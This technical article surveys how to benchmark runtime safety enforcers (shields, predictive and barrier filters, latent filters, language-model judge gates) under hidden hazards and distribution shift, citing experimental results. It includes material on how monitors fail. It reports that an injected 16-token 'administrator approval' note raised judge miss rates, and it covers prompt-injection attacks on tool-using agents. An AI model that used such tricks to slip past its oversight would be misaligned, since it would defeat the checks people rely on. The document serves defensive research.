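# Benchmark Environments for Comparing Runtime Safety Enforcement under Hidden Hazards and Distribution Shift

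## What runtime enforcement is and why it needs its own test environments

Runtime enforcement means checking each action an AI system proposes just before it takes effect, and blocking or replacing the ones that would lead to danger. The system that proposes the actions is the controller, which may be a trained policy, a scripted program or an agent built on a language model. The enforcer is the mechanism that checks the actions before they reach the environment, meaning whatever they affect. Roboticists tend to call the enforcer a safety filter, while researchers in reinforcement learning (where a program learns by trial and error from rewards) tend to call it a shield, and people who build language-model agents tend to call it a guardrail.

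Researchers need an environment where an enforcer can fail without hurting anyone to compare enforcers safely. The comparison is hardest when the enforcer cannot observe the danger directly and when conditions have changed since its designers built it.

### The loop

An experiment in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how the parts work together. A robot arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax must not get hotter than 72°C. The controller always proposes keeping the pan where it is. At each step, the enforcer uses a camera image to estimate whether keeping the pan there will lead to overheating. If so, it overrides the proposal and lifts the pan; otherwise, the arm stays put. The wax then warms or cools depending on what the arm did, and the cycle repeats with a new image.

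This enforcer's fallback, the action it takes after a block, is to lift the pan. Software agents need other fallbacks. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes an assistant that sends email and moves money for its user, under rules such as a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient. The enforcer has to decide before a tool call goes out, because nobody can recall a payment afterwards. It can allow the call, block it or substitute another one, and after a block the assistant may try something else.

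The controller can even be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up. That system contained no model of the pilot. Engineers can build an enforcer without relying on how the controller works, and they don't need to verify it again when the controller changes. Because the two are independent, an experimenter can also compare different enforcers or controllers by swapping one part and keeping the other.

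### Enforcement and safe training

Most published work is about the controller itself. Ng, Han and colleagues (*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, 2026) went through the titles of all 28,560 papers from three large machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025 and found eight to twelve times as much on training-time safety as on deployment-time safety.

Safe training usually works through the learning signal. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this. Developers can reshape the reward so that dangerous actions score badly, or add a second cost function that the learner has to keep low. Both methods produce a controller that tends to avoid danger, but neither blocks a dangerous action when the controller chooses one. An enforcer leaves the controller's tendencies alone and restricts which actions reach the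 environment, both during and after learning.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared learning with and without a shield in six small grid worlds. Averaged over the six, controllers that learned without a shield committed 3,153 violations during 5,000 episodes of learning and 1,023 afterwards. With a shield there were none in either phase. When the researchers phased the shield out gradually during learning, the controllers committed 5 violations afterwards, compared with 502 when they switched it off abruptly. Training can therefore do much of the enforcer's job, though in this experiment some violations always remained without the shield.

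Carr and colleagues computed each shield from a model with the same possible transitions as the test world, and their theorems guarantee zero violations in that case. The zero violations in the experiment therefore show only what enforcement achieves when its model is right.

Ng and colleagues go further and call training "structurally insufficient" for agents that run code, send messages and change databases. Part of their evidence is a survey of 52 documented incidents. The incidents show that trained systems fail, but only experiments can show how many of them an enforcer would have caught and how much useful work it would have blocked. No one serious proposes enforcement as a replacement for a decent controller, and Hobbs and colleagues explicitly warn against using it that way.

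### The decision process, in words and symbols

The standard description of such a loop is a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, P, R), where S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. At each step, taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the current state and action. The reward R(s, a) measures progress on the task. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone on a grid of cells. When the drone heads north beside a building, it reaches the next cell north with probability p, and the wind pushes it into the building with probability 1 − p.

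This assumes that the drone's exact state is available at every step. A partially observable Markov decision process drops the assumption. It adds a set Z of observations and a function O(z | s), the probability of observation z when the world is in state s. Controller and enforcer now have only the history h of past observations and actions. If they know the probabilities, they can condense h into a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

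b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

The sum predicts the state after the action, O weights each candidate state by how well it fits the new observation, and N makes the probabilities add up to one. Here a is the action the enforcer let through, which may differ from the one the controller proposed.

A cost constraint adds the safety requirement. Let the cost C(s, a, s′) be 1 when a step enters an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Over an episode of T steps the constraint reads:

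E[ Σₜ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

where E is the expected value and d the limit. If the experimenter ends the episode at the first entry, the left side is exactly the probability of a violation, an event in which the environment enters a state defined in advance as unsafe.

The right form for a safety limit depends on how much harm a single violation can do. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand et al., 2025) caps the long-run average cost per step. A cap of 0.02 would permit twenty violating steps in a thousand, which may be tolerable for a robot that brushes against boxes but is unacceptable for an assistant that deletes databases. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) addresses the second kind of case and caps the probability that an agent reaches an unsafe state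 before its task ends.

In this notation an enforcer is a function that takes the history h and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. Its decision depends on h, while the cost depends on the true state s.

### Hidden hazards, distribution shift, and the two together

A hidden hazard is a danger that depends on something the enforcer cannot determine from its current observation. In the kitchen, the hidden quantity is the temperature of the wax, which barely shows in a colour image. Kim and colleagues ran two enforcers for 20 trials each. The one with an added infrared camera lifted the pan every time, while the one with only the colour camera failed to lift it in 85% of trials. They distinguish two cases. If a designer has listed temperature as a quantity to track, the enforcer can at least represent its uncertainty about it. If the enforcer learned its own representation of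 the world from colour images, that representation may omit temperature entirely.

Good task performance won't reveal the gap. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that two histories can predict the same reward and still differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one.

The hidden quantity can also affect how the environment responds to actions. Kwon and colleagues model this with transitions that depend on a hidden parameter, φ. Their robots drive and push objects under varying friction, mass and gravity, and the enforcer has to infer φ from the last few movements.

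Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an enforcer or controller was built and those in which it is tested. Kwon and colleagues drew their parameters from between 0.3 and 1.7 for training, then tested on values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. Outside the laboratory, the shift may affect the sensors first. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, trace many subtle failures of machine perception to causes such as a change in the weather.

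Hidden hazards and distribution shift are harder to handle together than separately. When a hazard is hidden but there is no shift, the enforcer's belief is uncertain but its probabilities are right. Under a shift with a visible hazard, the enforcer may mispredict the next step, but a working thermometer lets it correct the error one step later. When the hazard is hidden and there is also a shift, the enforcer may make the same error without a direct reading to correct it.

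As an invented example, suppose that one pan in five is close to overheating, and that the enforcer's only cue is whether the wax looks solid. In the kitchen where engineers built the enforcer, wax looks solid in 90% of safe pans and 5% of nearly overheated ones. For a solid-looking pan, Bayes' rule gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 1.4%. If the enforcer intervenes only when the risk exceeds 5%, it correctly leaves the pan alone.

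Suppose the lights are now dimmed, and nearly overheated wax looks solid 60% of the time. When the image shows solid wax, the true risk is now 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.72), or about 14%. The enforcer still computes 1.4%, because neither the image nor the formula has changed. If a second, independent image also shows solid wax, the computed risk drops to 0.08% while the true risk is still 10%, so the enforcer goes from underestimating the risk about tenfold to underestimating it more than a hundredfold.

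One defence is to ignore probabilities. The shields of Carr and colleagues track only the set of states the world could be in, and block any action that could lead from that set to disaster. Their guarantee holds however the transition probabilities change, but it can fail if the model omits even one transition that the real environment can make. These shields can also intervene more than necessary. In the kitchen above, an enforcer of this type would lift every solid-looking pan, since any of them might be hot.

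Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees are always relative to its model of the world. Kwon and colleagues say the main risk of their own method is "false confidence" when people rely on its probabilities outside the conditions it assumes.

### What a small environment offers

The kitchen experiment also shows why realistic tests are poorly suited to settling this. Kim and colleagues needed an infrared camera to tell when the wax had actually overheated. Running 20 trials on a physical robot also gives imprecise estimates. The colour-camera enforcer lifted the pan 15% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 4% to 39%.

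In a small simulated environment the experimenter has the ground truth, meaning the true hazard state and transition probabilities, because the experimenter wrote them down. Sometimes that allows an exact answer with no sampling at all. Baheri and Wei used a grid of 7 × 7 cells with an unsafe block in the middle, where each move slips with probability 0.16 and an episode lasts 16 steps. Write D(s) for the actions that the enforcer permits in state s, and Vₖ(s) for the highest probability of a violation within k steps that any controller could bring about. V₀ is 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere; unsafe states keep the value 1, and for every other state

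Vₖ(s) = max over a in D(s) of Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ₋₁(s′)

Sixteen rounds of this give the true worst-case risk, which was 0.009. Baheri and Wei's enforcer, working from logged data without the true probabilities, had certified a risk of at most 0.072. That bound was valid but about eight times the true risk, a gap that could not have been measured without the exact answer. They then repeated the procedure on 100 fresh datasets at each of two sample sizes, and the bound held every time.

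Exact answers are harder to compute when the state is hidden, but very small cases can still be solved. Ray solved a two-step model completely and found that, at a permitted risk of 0.05, the best enforcer with full memory of the episode has a cost of 0.551, compared with 0.863 for the best one that uses only the current risk score and the time.

Ray proves that scoring enforcers on recordings of past behaviour cannot work in general. Two systems can behave identically as long as nobody interferes, but after a block, one stops and the other proposes a fresh violation. Recordings made without an enforcer are the same for both, yet an enforcer needs more interventions to keep the second one safe. The environment therefore has to respond to the enforcer's decisions, and it has to take few enough resources to rerun from the same starting point with each enforcer.

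Small test environments can take forms other than a grid. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) recasts puzzles from the AI Safety Gridworlds as short office tasks, such as a database migration in which one option irreversibly replaces the schema.

### What the environment has to provide

The first requirement, which follows from the kitchen example, is that the experimenter must know the true state of the hazard at every step while keeping it hidden from the enforcer.

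The shift has to be adjustable, preferably one quantity at a time. When Kwon and colleagues tested under unfamiliar friction and gravity, they also added obstacles. This makes the test harder, but if violations rise, we can't tell from the result alone whether the new physics or the obstacles caused the increase.

Test environments need interchangeable controllers and enforcers. Baheri and Wei show why in their second environment, a simulated file system where they compared five enforcers built from the same logs. With a competent controller, all five had 99% task success and no interventions. When the controller was adversarial, three of them kept the risk at zero, but the other two allowed harm every time despite having certificates of zero risk.

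Finally, the environment has to record harm and task success separately. In *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, 37.8% of unguarded runs reached the goal but broke a safety constraint on the way, so a success score alone would have counted them as good runs. A harm score alone would miss differences in task success. With Baheri and Wei's enforcer in place, none of seven controllers caused harm in 150 episodes each. The enforcer also raised one small language model's task success from 3.3% to 38.7%, because after a block the model went back for a confirmation it had skipped. A still smaller model began every episode with a forbidden call and ended it in a safe halt, without ever finishing the task.

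## The enforcement designs to be compared

Enforcers differ in what a designer must know to build them, when they intervene, and what they do with an action they reject. Any guarantee they offer depends on an assumption about the world, and a good test environment lets the experimenter violate that assumption. The designs below are ordered from those that need an exact specification of the danger to those that estimate it from data.

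### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a test that a program can run on every proposed action, such as "no transfer may take today's total for this recipient above the cap". The designer must think of the rule in advance, and the enforcer must be able to evaluate it from the data it has, in this example the amounts already sent, the amount proposed and the date. The enforcer usually just blocks any action that fails the test.

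Ray defines two properties for such enforcers. An enforcer is sound if the actions that take effect never break the policy, whatever the controller proposes. It is transparent if it changes nothing as long as the controller's proposals comply with the policy. Neither property is much use without the other, since an enforcer that blocks everything is sound and one that allows everything is transparent.

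Ray proves that a rule-based enforcer can have both if every breach is recognisable at the moment it happens and the enforcer's memory can hold the record needed to recognise it. The transfer cap meets both conditions, because one running total per recipient and day is enough. The rule "A confirmation must eventually follow every payment" fails the first condition, because the agent could always still send the confirmation later. The enforcer has to decide on the payment before then, and blocking it would interfere with an agent that was going to confirm.

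The proof assumes that the facts a rule relies on are correct, and this is the assumption to test. For example, an experimenter could give one recipient two account numbers, so that each account's running total stays under the cap but the two totals together exceed it.

The common complaint that rules look at one action at a time is correct for policy engines that keep no memory. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) gives the example of a $4,800 transfer, which looks normal alone but looks like fraud when it is the fifth in a row to the same destination. A rule with a running total would catch this pattern if somebody had thought to write it. Both kinds of rules miss dangers that nobody thought to write a rule for.

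### Shields computed from a model

A shield replaces the handwritten rule with a calculation. The designer supplies a model of the environment and marks the unsafe states, and a program works out which actions keep the system away from them. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any controller could achieve. The risk of taking action a now, and acting as safely as possible afterwards, is then

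Q(s, a) = Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A classical shield allows action a in state s only if Q(s, a) = V(s), meaning that the action adds no avoidable risk. If V is zero at the start, the system never reaches an unsafe state, whatever the controller proposes.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) extends safety and permissiveness to limits on the probability of a safety violation. A shield has strong safety if it keeps every controller within that limit. It has strong permissiveness if it never changes a controller already within the limit. Classical shields have both properties when the limit is zero.

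A limit of zero is often impractical. If a gust has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing a drone into a wall, a classical shield will avoid that stretch of wall whenever a risk-free alternative exists, even if that means staying on the ground. Engineers therefore developed δ-shields, which tolerate some added risk at each step. A δ-shield allows an action if δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s), with δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action's risk may be at most twice the lowest risk available from the current state.

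The δ-shield limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. Heck and colleagues show why with a small chain of states, retold here as a journey with a risk limit of 0.2. The route passes two junctions and ends with a stretch that always carries a risk of 0.1. At each junction the controller can take a safe path or a shortcut with a risk of 0.1. The lowest risk available from either junction is 0.1, and a single shortcut raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The δ-shield allows the shortcut both times because this is less than double the lowest risk. A controller that takes both shortcuts has a total risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271, which is over the limit. With ten such junctions the total would be 0.69, and the δ-shield would still allow every shortcut because it does not track the risks already taken.

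### Why no probabilistic shield is both safe and fully permissive

Giving the shield a memory helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield, with or without memory, can have both strong safety and strong permissiveness in every environment when the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1.

Their proof uses only five states. A coin toss sends the system left or right, and each branch offers a safe action and a risky one that always ends in a violation. The limit on total risk is 0.5. One controller takes the risky action only on the left and another only on the right. Each has a total risk of 0.5, so a fully permissive shield has to leave both unchanged. A reckless controller takes the risky action on both sides and has a total risk of 1, so a safe shield has to change its action on at least one side.

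Suppose the coin sends the system left and the controller proposes the risky action. The proposal could come from the left-only controller or the reckless one, since they differ only in what they would do on the right, which this run never reaches. If the shield blocks the action, it interferes with the left-only controller, which was safe. If the shield allows the action, it must block the risky action on the right to stop the reckless controller, and that interferes with the right-only controller, which was also safe.

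A shield that could read the controller's whole plan would escape the problem. It would then no longer be independent of the controller, however.

The designer can choose a shield that allows the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for any p, so every such shield is safe, and none can allow anything more without breaking the limit. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated. The best p depends on which branch the user needs more, with p = 1 best for the left and p = 0 for the right. A comparison of shields under a probabilistic limit will therefore probably show a trade-off. One shield wins outright only if it does at least as well on both safety and permissiveness with every controller tested.

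Two of their designs are at opposite ends of the range. The optimistic shield assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible on every path not taken. It adds up the extra risk the controller has taken, weighted by how likely the path was, and intervenes when the sum exceeds the budget. It is fully permissive, but in the coin-toss example it allows the risky action whichever way the coin lands, so the reckless controller causes a violation every time. The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the paths not taken. It is always safe, but in the same example it blocks the risky action whichever way the coin lands.

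### The same shields with timid, greedy and random controllers

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on three small grid worlds and a power-management problem. They used three controllers: a greedy one that pursued reward and ignored safety, a timid one that had learned to prefer safe choices, and a random one that chose each available action with equal probability.

The comparison included the classical shield, a δ-shield, and three shields that start as classical shields and gain permissions one at a time. The δ-shield limits the added risk by subtraction because multiplying is useless where V is zero. The other three accept a new permission only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The offline version works through recorded decisions, the online version updates between episodes, and the memoryless version ignores how the system reached its current state.

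The table gives results for a delivery drone on a 13 × 8 grid with a risk limit of 0.2. Each cell shows the probability of a violation, then the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed.

| Controller (risk without a shield) | Classical | δ-shield | Offline | Online | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (0.240) | 0.000, 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% | 0.160, 54% | 0.054, 24% |
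| Timid (0.014) | 0.000, 55% | 0.014, 100% | 0.011, 86% | 0.009, 81% | 0.001, 64% |
| Random (0.962) | 0.000, 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0.000, 72% | 0.000, 72% | 0.027, 81% |

With the greedy controller, the δ-shield never intervened, so the risk stayed above the limit. The offline shield reached exactly the permitted risk and allowed three times as many actions as the classical one. The timid controller was already far within the limit, so the ideal enforcer would have blocked none of its actions. The δ-shield blocked none, while the classical shield blocked 45%. With the random controller, the offline and online shields were no better than the classical one, and the δ-shield allowed the most actions while staying within the limit.

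In the power-management problem, with a risk limit of 0.05, the δ-shield left the greedy controller's risk at 0.479, while the offline shield held it to 0.050 and still allowed 85% of actions. An experimenter who had tested only the random controller would have picked the δ-shield. The share of allowed actions is only a rough measure of permissiveness, because some of the greedy controller's actions should have been blocked.

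The online shield may add permissions between episodes but not during one, a restriction that is easy to get wrong when implementing it. In the coin-toss example, a shield that updated at every step would allow the risky action on the left because doing so keeps the total at 0.5. It would then allow the risky action on the right for the same reason, because it would start again from the same initial shield. Each update looks safe on its own, but together they allow the reckless controller to take the risky action on both sides.

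All the guarantees with a non-zero limit depend on correct transition probabilities, so a test should vary them. If the shortcuts in the earlier journey actually carry a risk of 0.15, a shield that allows only one of them already has a total risk of 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.235. A classical shield with a limit of zero would be unaffected, since it depends only on which transitions are possible.

### Shields that track a belief

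The shields above read the true state, which a hidden hazard makes impossible. The shields of Carr and colleagues, mentioned earlier, work instead from the set B of states that the system could be in. After action a and observation z, the new set is

B′ = { s′ : O(z | s′) > 0 and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }

The shield tracks the set of states the system could be in, using the belief update from the previous section without the probabilities. A set is winning if some way of acting from it is certain to avoid the unsafe states and eventually reach the goal, whichever state in the set is the true one. The shield allows an action only if every observation that could follow leads to another winning set. The definition includes the goal because a shield that only avoids unsafe states can lead the system into a position where the shield has to block every action.

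In one test world, the controller has to reach a door before a faster robot catches it. The controller can see only two cells away, but it can use a turn to scan the whole grid. During one run, the shield blocked the moves south and east, and the controller scanned instead, which narrowed down where the robot could be. With a belief-tracking shield, a controller can therefore benefit from gathering information, and a test environment with no information-gathering action would hide this advantage.

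In the same world, the shield blocked moves that would very rarely have caused a collision, and Carr and colleagues found that learning with the shield was only marginally better than learning without it. A shield also doesn't steer towards the goal, and a controller choosing at random among the allowed moves reached the door in only 8% of runs.

A benchmark should test these shields by breaking their assumption about which transitions are possible. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield built only to avoid danger stays safe if its model includes transitions that never happen, although the extra transitions may make it block more actions. If the shield must also guarantee that the goal stays reachable, its list of possible transitions has to be exactly right. Adaptive shields, such as the one by Kwon and colleagues, estimate a hidden parameter while running instead of allowing for every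 possibility.

### Predictive filters with a backup plan

A grid has few enough states to list, but a car or a robot arm moves through a continuous range of positions and speeds. Predictive filters handle this by planning a short way ahead. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the standard form. At each step, the filter looks for sequences of L actions that keep every predicted state safe and end in a set of states where a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. Among these, it chooses one whose first action is as close as possible to the controller's proposal. For a car, the final set might be the states in which it is parked off the road.

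The filter executes the first action, keeps the rest of the sequence as a backup plan, and searches for a new sequence at the next step. If it can't find one, it follows the backup plan until it can, or until the system reaches the safe final set.

For this to work, the designer needs the current state, a model that predicts the next one and a bound on the model's prediction error. Krasowski and colleagues call a model conformant if it covers everything safety-relevant that the real system can do, and they restrict their analysis to states that the enforcer can observe. Moving obstacles are also a problem, because a place where it is safe to stop now may not be safe later. Krasowski and colleagues know of no straightforward way to keep the guarantee in that case.

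A hidden change in friction is a particularly good test because the filter and its backup plan rely on the same friction estimate. If the road is icier than estimated, the filter will accept actions it should reject, and the backup will brake too late. An environment in which the backup always works would not reveal this double failure, nor would a score that counts every switch to the backup as a rescue.

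### Barrier-function and reachability filters

A barrier function avoids planning by giving every state a number that says how much room is left. The function B is positive in a region that contains no failures, and the filter accepts an action a in state s if

B(f(s, a)) ≥ α · B(s)

where f predicts the next state and α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. With α = 0.9, a margin of 10 may drop to 9 and then to 8.1, so the system can approach the boundary but never cross it. If the proposed action fails the test, the filter picks the closest one that passes. A higher α makes the filter step in earlier and more gently.

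The difficulty is finding B. The distance to the nearest wall won't do, since a fast car two metres from a wall may already be unable to stop. Reachability analysis solves this by computing the outcome of the best possible effort:

V(s) = min { ℓ(s), maxₐ V(f(s, a)) }

Here V is a safety margin, not the probability used for shields. The function ℓ(s) gives the current margin, which is negative in a failure. V(s) is the smallest margin the system will have if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if the system has not failed yet. The simplest filter lets the controller act until V is about to reach zero, then switches to the safest policy. V can also serve as the barrier function B.

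Exact methods compute V on a grid over the whole state space, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For more than a handful of variables, designers train a neural network to approximate V and lose the formal guarantee. A benchmark should break the same assumptions as for predictive filters, along with the assumption that the approximation is accurate. Experimenters can check that accuracy in a small environment by comparing the approximation with the exact solution.

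### Filters on learned latent states

Latent safety filters learn ℓ from images, because a failure such as sweets spilling out of a bag is hard to write down as a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) first trained a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers (the latent state) and predicts how an action will change it. People labelled images as failures or not, and a classifier trained on those labels replaced ℓ. A learning algorithm then approximated V by trying out actions inside the world model, which caused no further real spills. At runtime, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and switches to the safest policy if V falls below a threshold.

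They tested the method on a simulated car whose true V they could compute. From 250 starting points where a collision was avoidable, the image-based filter kept the car safe in 240, and a learned filter with access to the true state did so in 246. In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The filter cut violations from 36% to 20% of runs and raised safe successes from 64% to 80%. In one recorded failure, it predicted the blocks' fall at step 14, when they had just begun to tip, while the classifier alone detected the failure only at step 28.

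Any assurance from such a filter applies only to the world as represented in its training data. When the researchers left right turns out of the car's data, the filter was too cautious because it treated states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car. The colour-camera filter in the hotplate experiment was not cautious enough because its data lacked the temperature.

How the filter intervenes matters as much as when. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) had a robot lift an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the robot spilled sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in 38%. A filter that switched to the safest policy prevented every spill but left the robot stalled in 62% of trials, so the success rate was still 38%. A barrier-function filter, which adjusted the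 proposed action instead of discarding it, also prevented every spill, and the robot succeeded in 80% of trials.

The smoother filter needed two changes in training. A classifier's output jumps from "safe" to "failed" with little in between, so the filter can't use it to determine which of two acceptable actions is safer. The researchers therefore penalised steep changes in the output. They also trained V on actions from the ordinary controller, because a network trained only on very cautious actions is unreliable for all others. Without this second change, the filter allowed spills in 20% of trials in a separate lifting test.

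### Judges and risk estimates for language-model agents

Some policies for software agents depend on facts that no program can check exactly, such as whether an email contains personal information, which depends on what the text means. For these policies, the enforcer uses a judge model, typically another language model, to score the action, and blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. The enforcer will sometimes miss a violation and sometimes block a harmless action. Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless actions but misses more violations.

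Ray shows that, for a single decision, the information available to the judge determines the lowest possible rate of false blocks for every rate of misses. No ensemble or wrapper that uses the same information can do better, so any improvement beyond this limit requires new information. This matters for hidden hazards because even a more capable judge can't detect a danger that leaves no trace in its input.

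One of Ray's tests isolates such a case. Each pair had the same action and the same instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one member and from untrusted tool output in the other. A judge that looked only at the action would have been right half the time. When the context was included, a model with 0.5 billion parameters was still right only 50% of the time, while one with 3 billion was right 56% of the time and one with 7 billion 97%.

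A judge can also come with a certificate that bounds the probability of an unsafe episode. If the enforcer misses at most a share d/H of violations at each of H steps, that probability is at most d. Ray's method sets the threshold using known violations and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but it does need the violations in deployment to resemble those used for calibration.

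Such a certificate can be valid but useless because the judge blocks too many harmless instructions. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 short instructions (35 of them malicious) from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents. With a permitted miss rate of 5%, every judge's certified threshold blocked all the instructions. At 10%, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

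The small sample alone can explain the result at 5%. Half the malicious instructions, 17 or 18, were available for calibration. The standard rule adds 1/(n + 1) to the observed miss rate in case the next violation is unlike any in the calibration set, and with n = 18 this addition alone is 5.3%. Certifying 5% requires at least 19 violating examples, and certifying 1% requires at least 99. An environment that can generate violations on demand can supply enough examples.

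The assumption behind the certificate is also easy to break. When Ray added a 16-token note about administrator approval to the text given to the judges, the miss rate at a fixed threshold rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested.

Ray then used two judges to gate a working agent's calls, for 949 episodes each. Without a gate, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of episodes and the agent completed 25.4% of its tasks. A strict gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut the attack success rate to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls and task success fell to 18.0%. A lighter gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and left task success at 24.3%, but the attack success rate fell only to 3.2%, a drop that could be due to chance.

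In a separate set of 389 paired runs, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the figures were 29 and 22. When an attack succeeded only with a gate, the agent's reaction to a block had made things worse. Memory helps the enforcer deal with such reactions. In Ray's two-step model, the best fixed threshold had a loss of 1.137, about twice that of the best enforcer with full memory.

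Marín and Chaudhary propose estimating the danger that no single action reveals. Their enforcer, RiskGate, allows an action x only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε

where S estimates the agent's capacity to act correctly and ε is a safety margin. U measures how far the agent's recent behaviour has drifted from a reference period. SB looks for unequal treatment of different groups of people. RG compares the sequence of actions with known harmful patterns, such as the repeated transfers. Later stages of the system can tighten a decision but never relax it.

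They have published the design and an implementation but no quantitative evaluation. They present the three terms as sufficient for documented failures and allow for more to be added. A test environment could check the central claim by counting how often the true risk exceeds the estimated bound. A good first test would change the environment without changing the agent's behaviour. U measures drift in the agent, so a change in the environment alone should not raise it.

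### Replacing, projecting or masking an action

Two enforcers can agree on which actions are unsafe and still produce different results, because they handle those actions differently. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three methods. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, such as a random safe action or an emergency stop. Projection picks the safe action closest to the unsafe one. Masking offers the controller only safe actions, so the enforcer must work out the whole safe set before the controller chooses.

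Their benchmark was the first to compare all three, using five learning algorithms on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Every method prevented all violations. Replacement performed best on average, although it was the simplest method, and adding a reward penalty whenever the enforcer intervened improved learning further.

Later work explains part of why projection did worse. Suppose a steering command can be anything up to 1 but only values up to 0.3 are safe. Commands of 0.4 and 0.9 both become 0.3 and earn the same reward, so the learner can't tell from the reward that 0.4 was closer to the safe range. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. They compared two arrangements on four tasks. In one, the learner treats the filter as part of the environment, and in the other, the filter is a layer inside the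 controller, so learning signals pass through it.

For controllers that always choose the same action in the same state, aliasing did more damage with the filter inside, and several training runs never converged. Penalising the distance between the proposed and corrected actions fixed this. The improved inside version then matched or beat the outside one, but took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. In a navigation task where the best route runs along the edge of the unsafe area, however, the penalties slightly lowered the performance of the other type of controller tested, which chooses its actions partly at random.

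The evidence on masking is also mixed. Krasowski and colleagues' version for continuous actions required the safe set to be a box with the same centre as the full range of actions, which can rule out many safe actions. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests ray masking, which moves actions along a straight line into the safe set. In balancing tasks, a smooth variant converged slightly more reliably than projection but produced significantly worse controllers. *X-Safe* (2026) applies masking to robot arms and corrects a movement along the direction the controller proposed, partly to avoid the instabilities of projection.

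Most of this evidence concerns controllers that learn with the enforcer in place. Aliasing doesn't matter for a finished controller, but the bag-lifting trials show that the form of correction can still double the success rate. To find out which part of an enforcer is responsible for a result, an experimenter has to keep the test for danger fixed and change only the correction. Some methods don't work in every environment. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, such as the difference between two steering angles. Krasowski and colleagues note that there may be no such measure when the actions are separate options. It is hard to say, for example, which safe email is nearest to an unsafe one.

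## Building hazards the enforcer cannot see

A designer can hide a hazard from an enforcer in four ways. The sensors may not measure the dangerous quantity. The hazard may become visible only once it happens. It may depend on an event several steps earlier. Or it may be observable but missing from the data engineers used to build the enforcer.

These four need different remedies. A thermal camera reveals hot wax, but no camera helps an enforcer prevent an accident unlike any it has encountered. An environment that mixes all four can show that an enforcer failed without showing why, so it is best to build each of them separately first.

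### Dangers the sensors do not measure

For example, Kim and colleagues trained the filters in their hotplate experiment on 180 recordings in which a person steered the arm up and down over the hotplate. Their software labelled a moment as a failure when the average brightness of the wax in the infrared image exceeded 0.75, which corresponds to 72°C. The colour-camera filter learned from these labels but never received the infrared images. As described earlier, it failed in 85% of trials, while the filter with both cameras failed in none.

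Late alarms don't fully explain these failures. On average, the colour-camera filter switched to its fallback at a brightness of 0.587, well before the limit, but the learned fallback usually left the pan in place. Kim and colleagues conclude that a filter can learn that it should intervene without learning how.

A third filter received only colour images but had to predict the infrared images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials, although a colour image revealed very little about the temperature. It did so by lifting early, at an average brightness of 0.522, compared with 0.695 for the filter with both cameras. An environment therefore has to record the true temperature at every intervention, because these two filters would look equally good if it recorded only burns.

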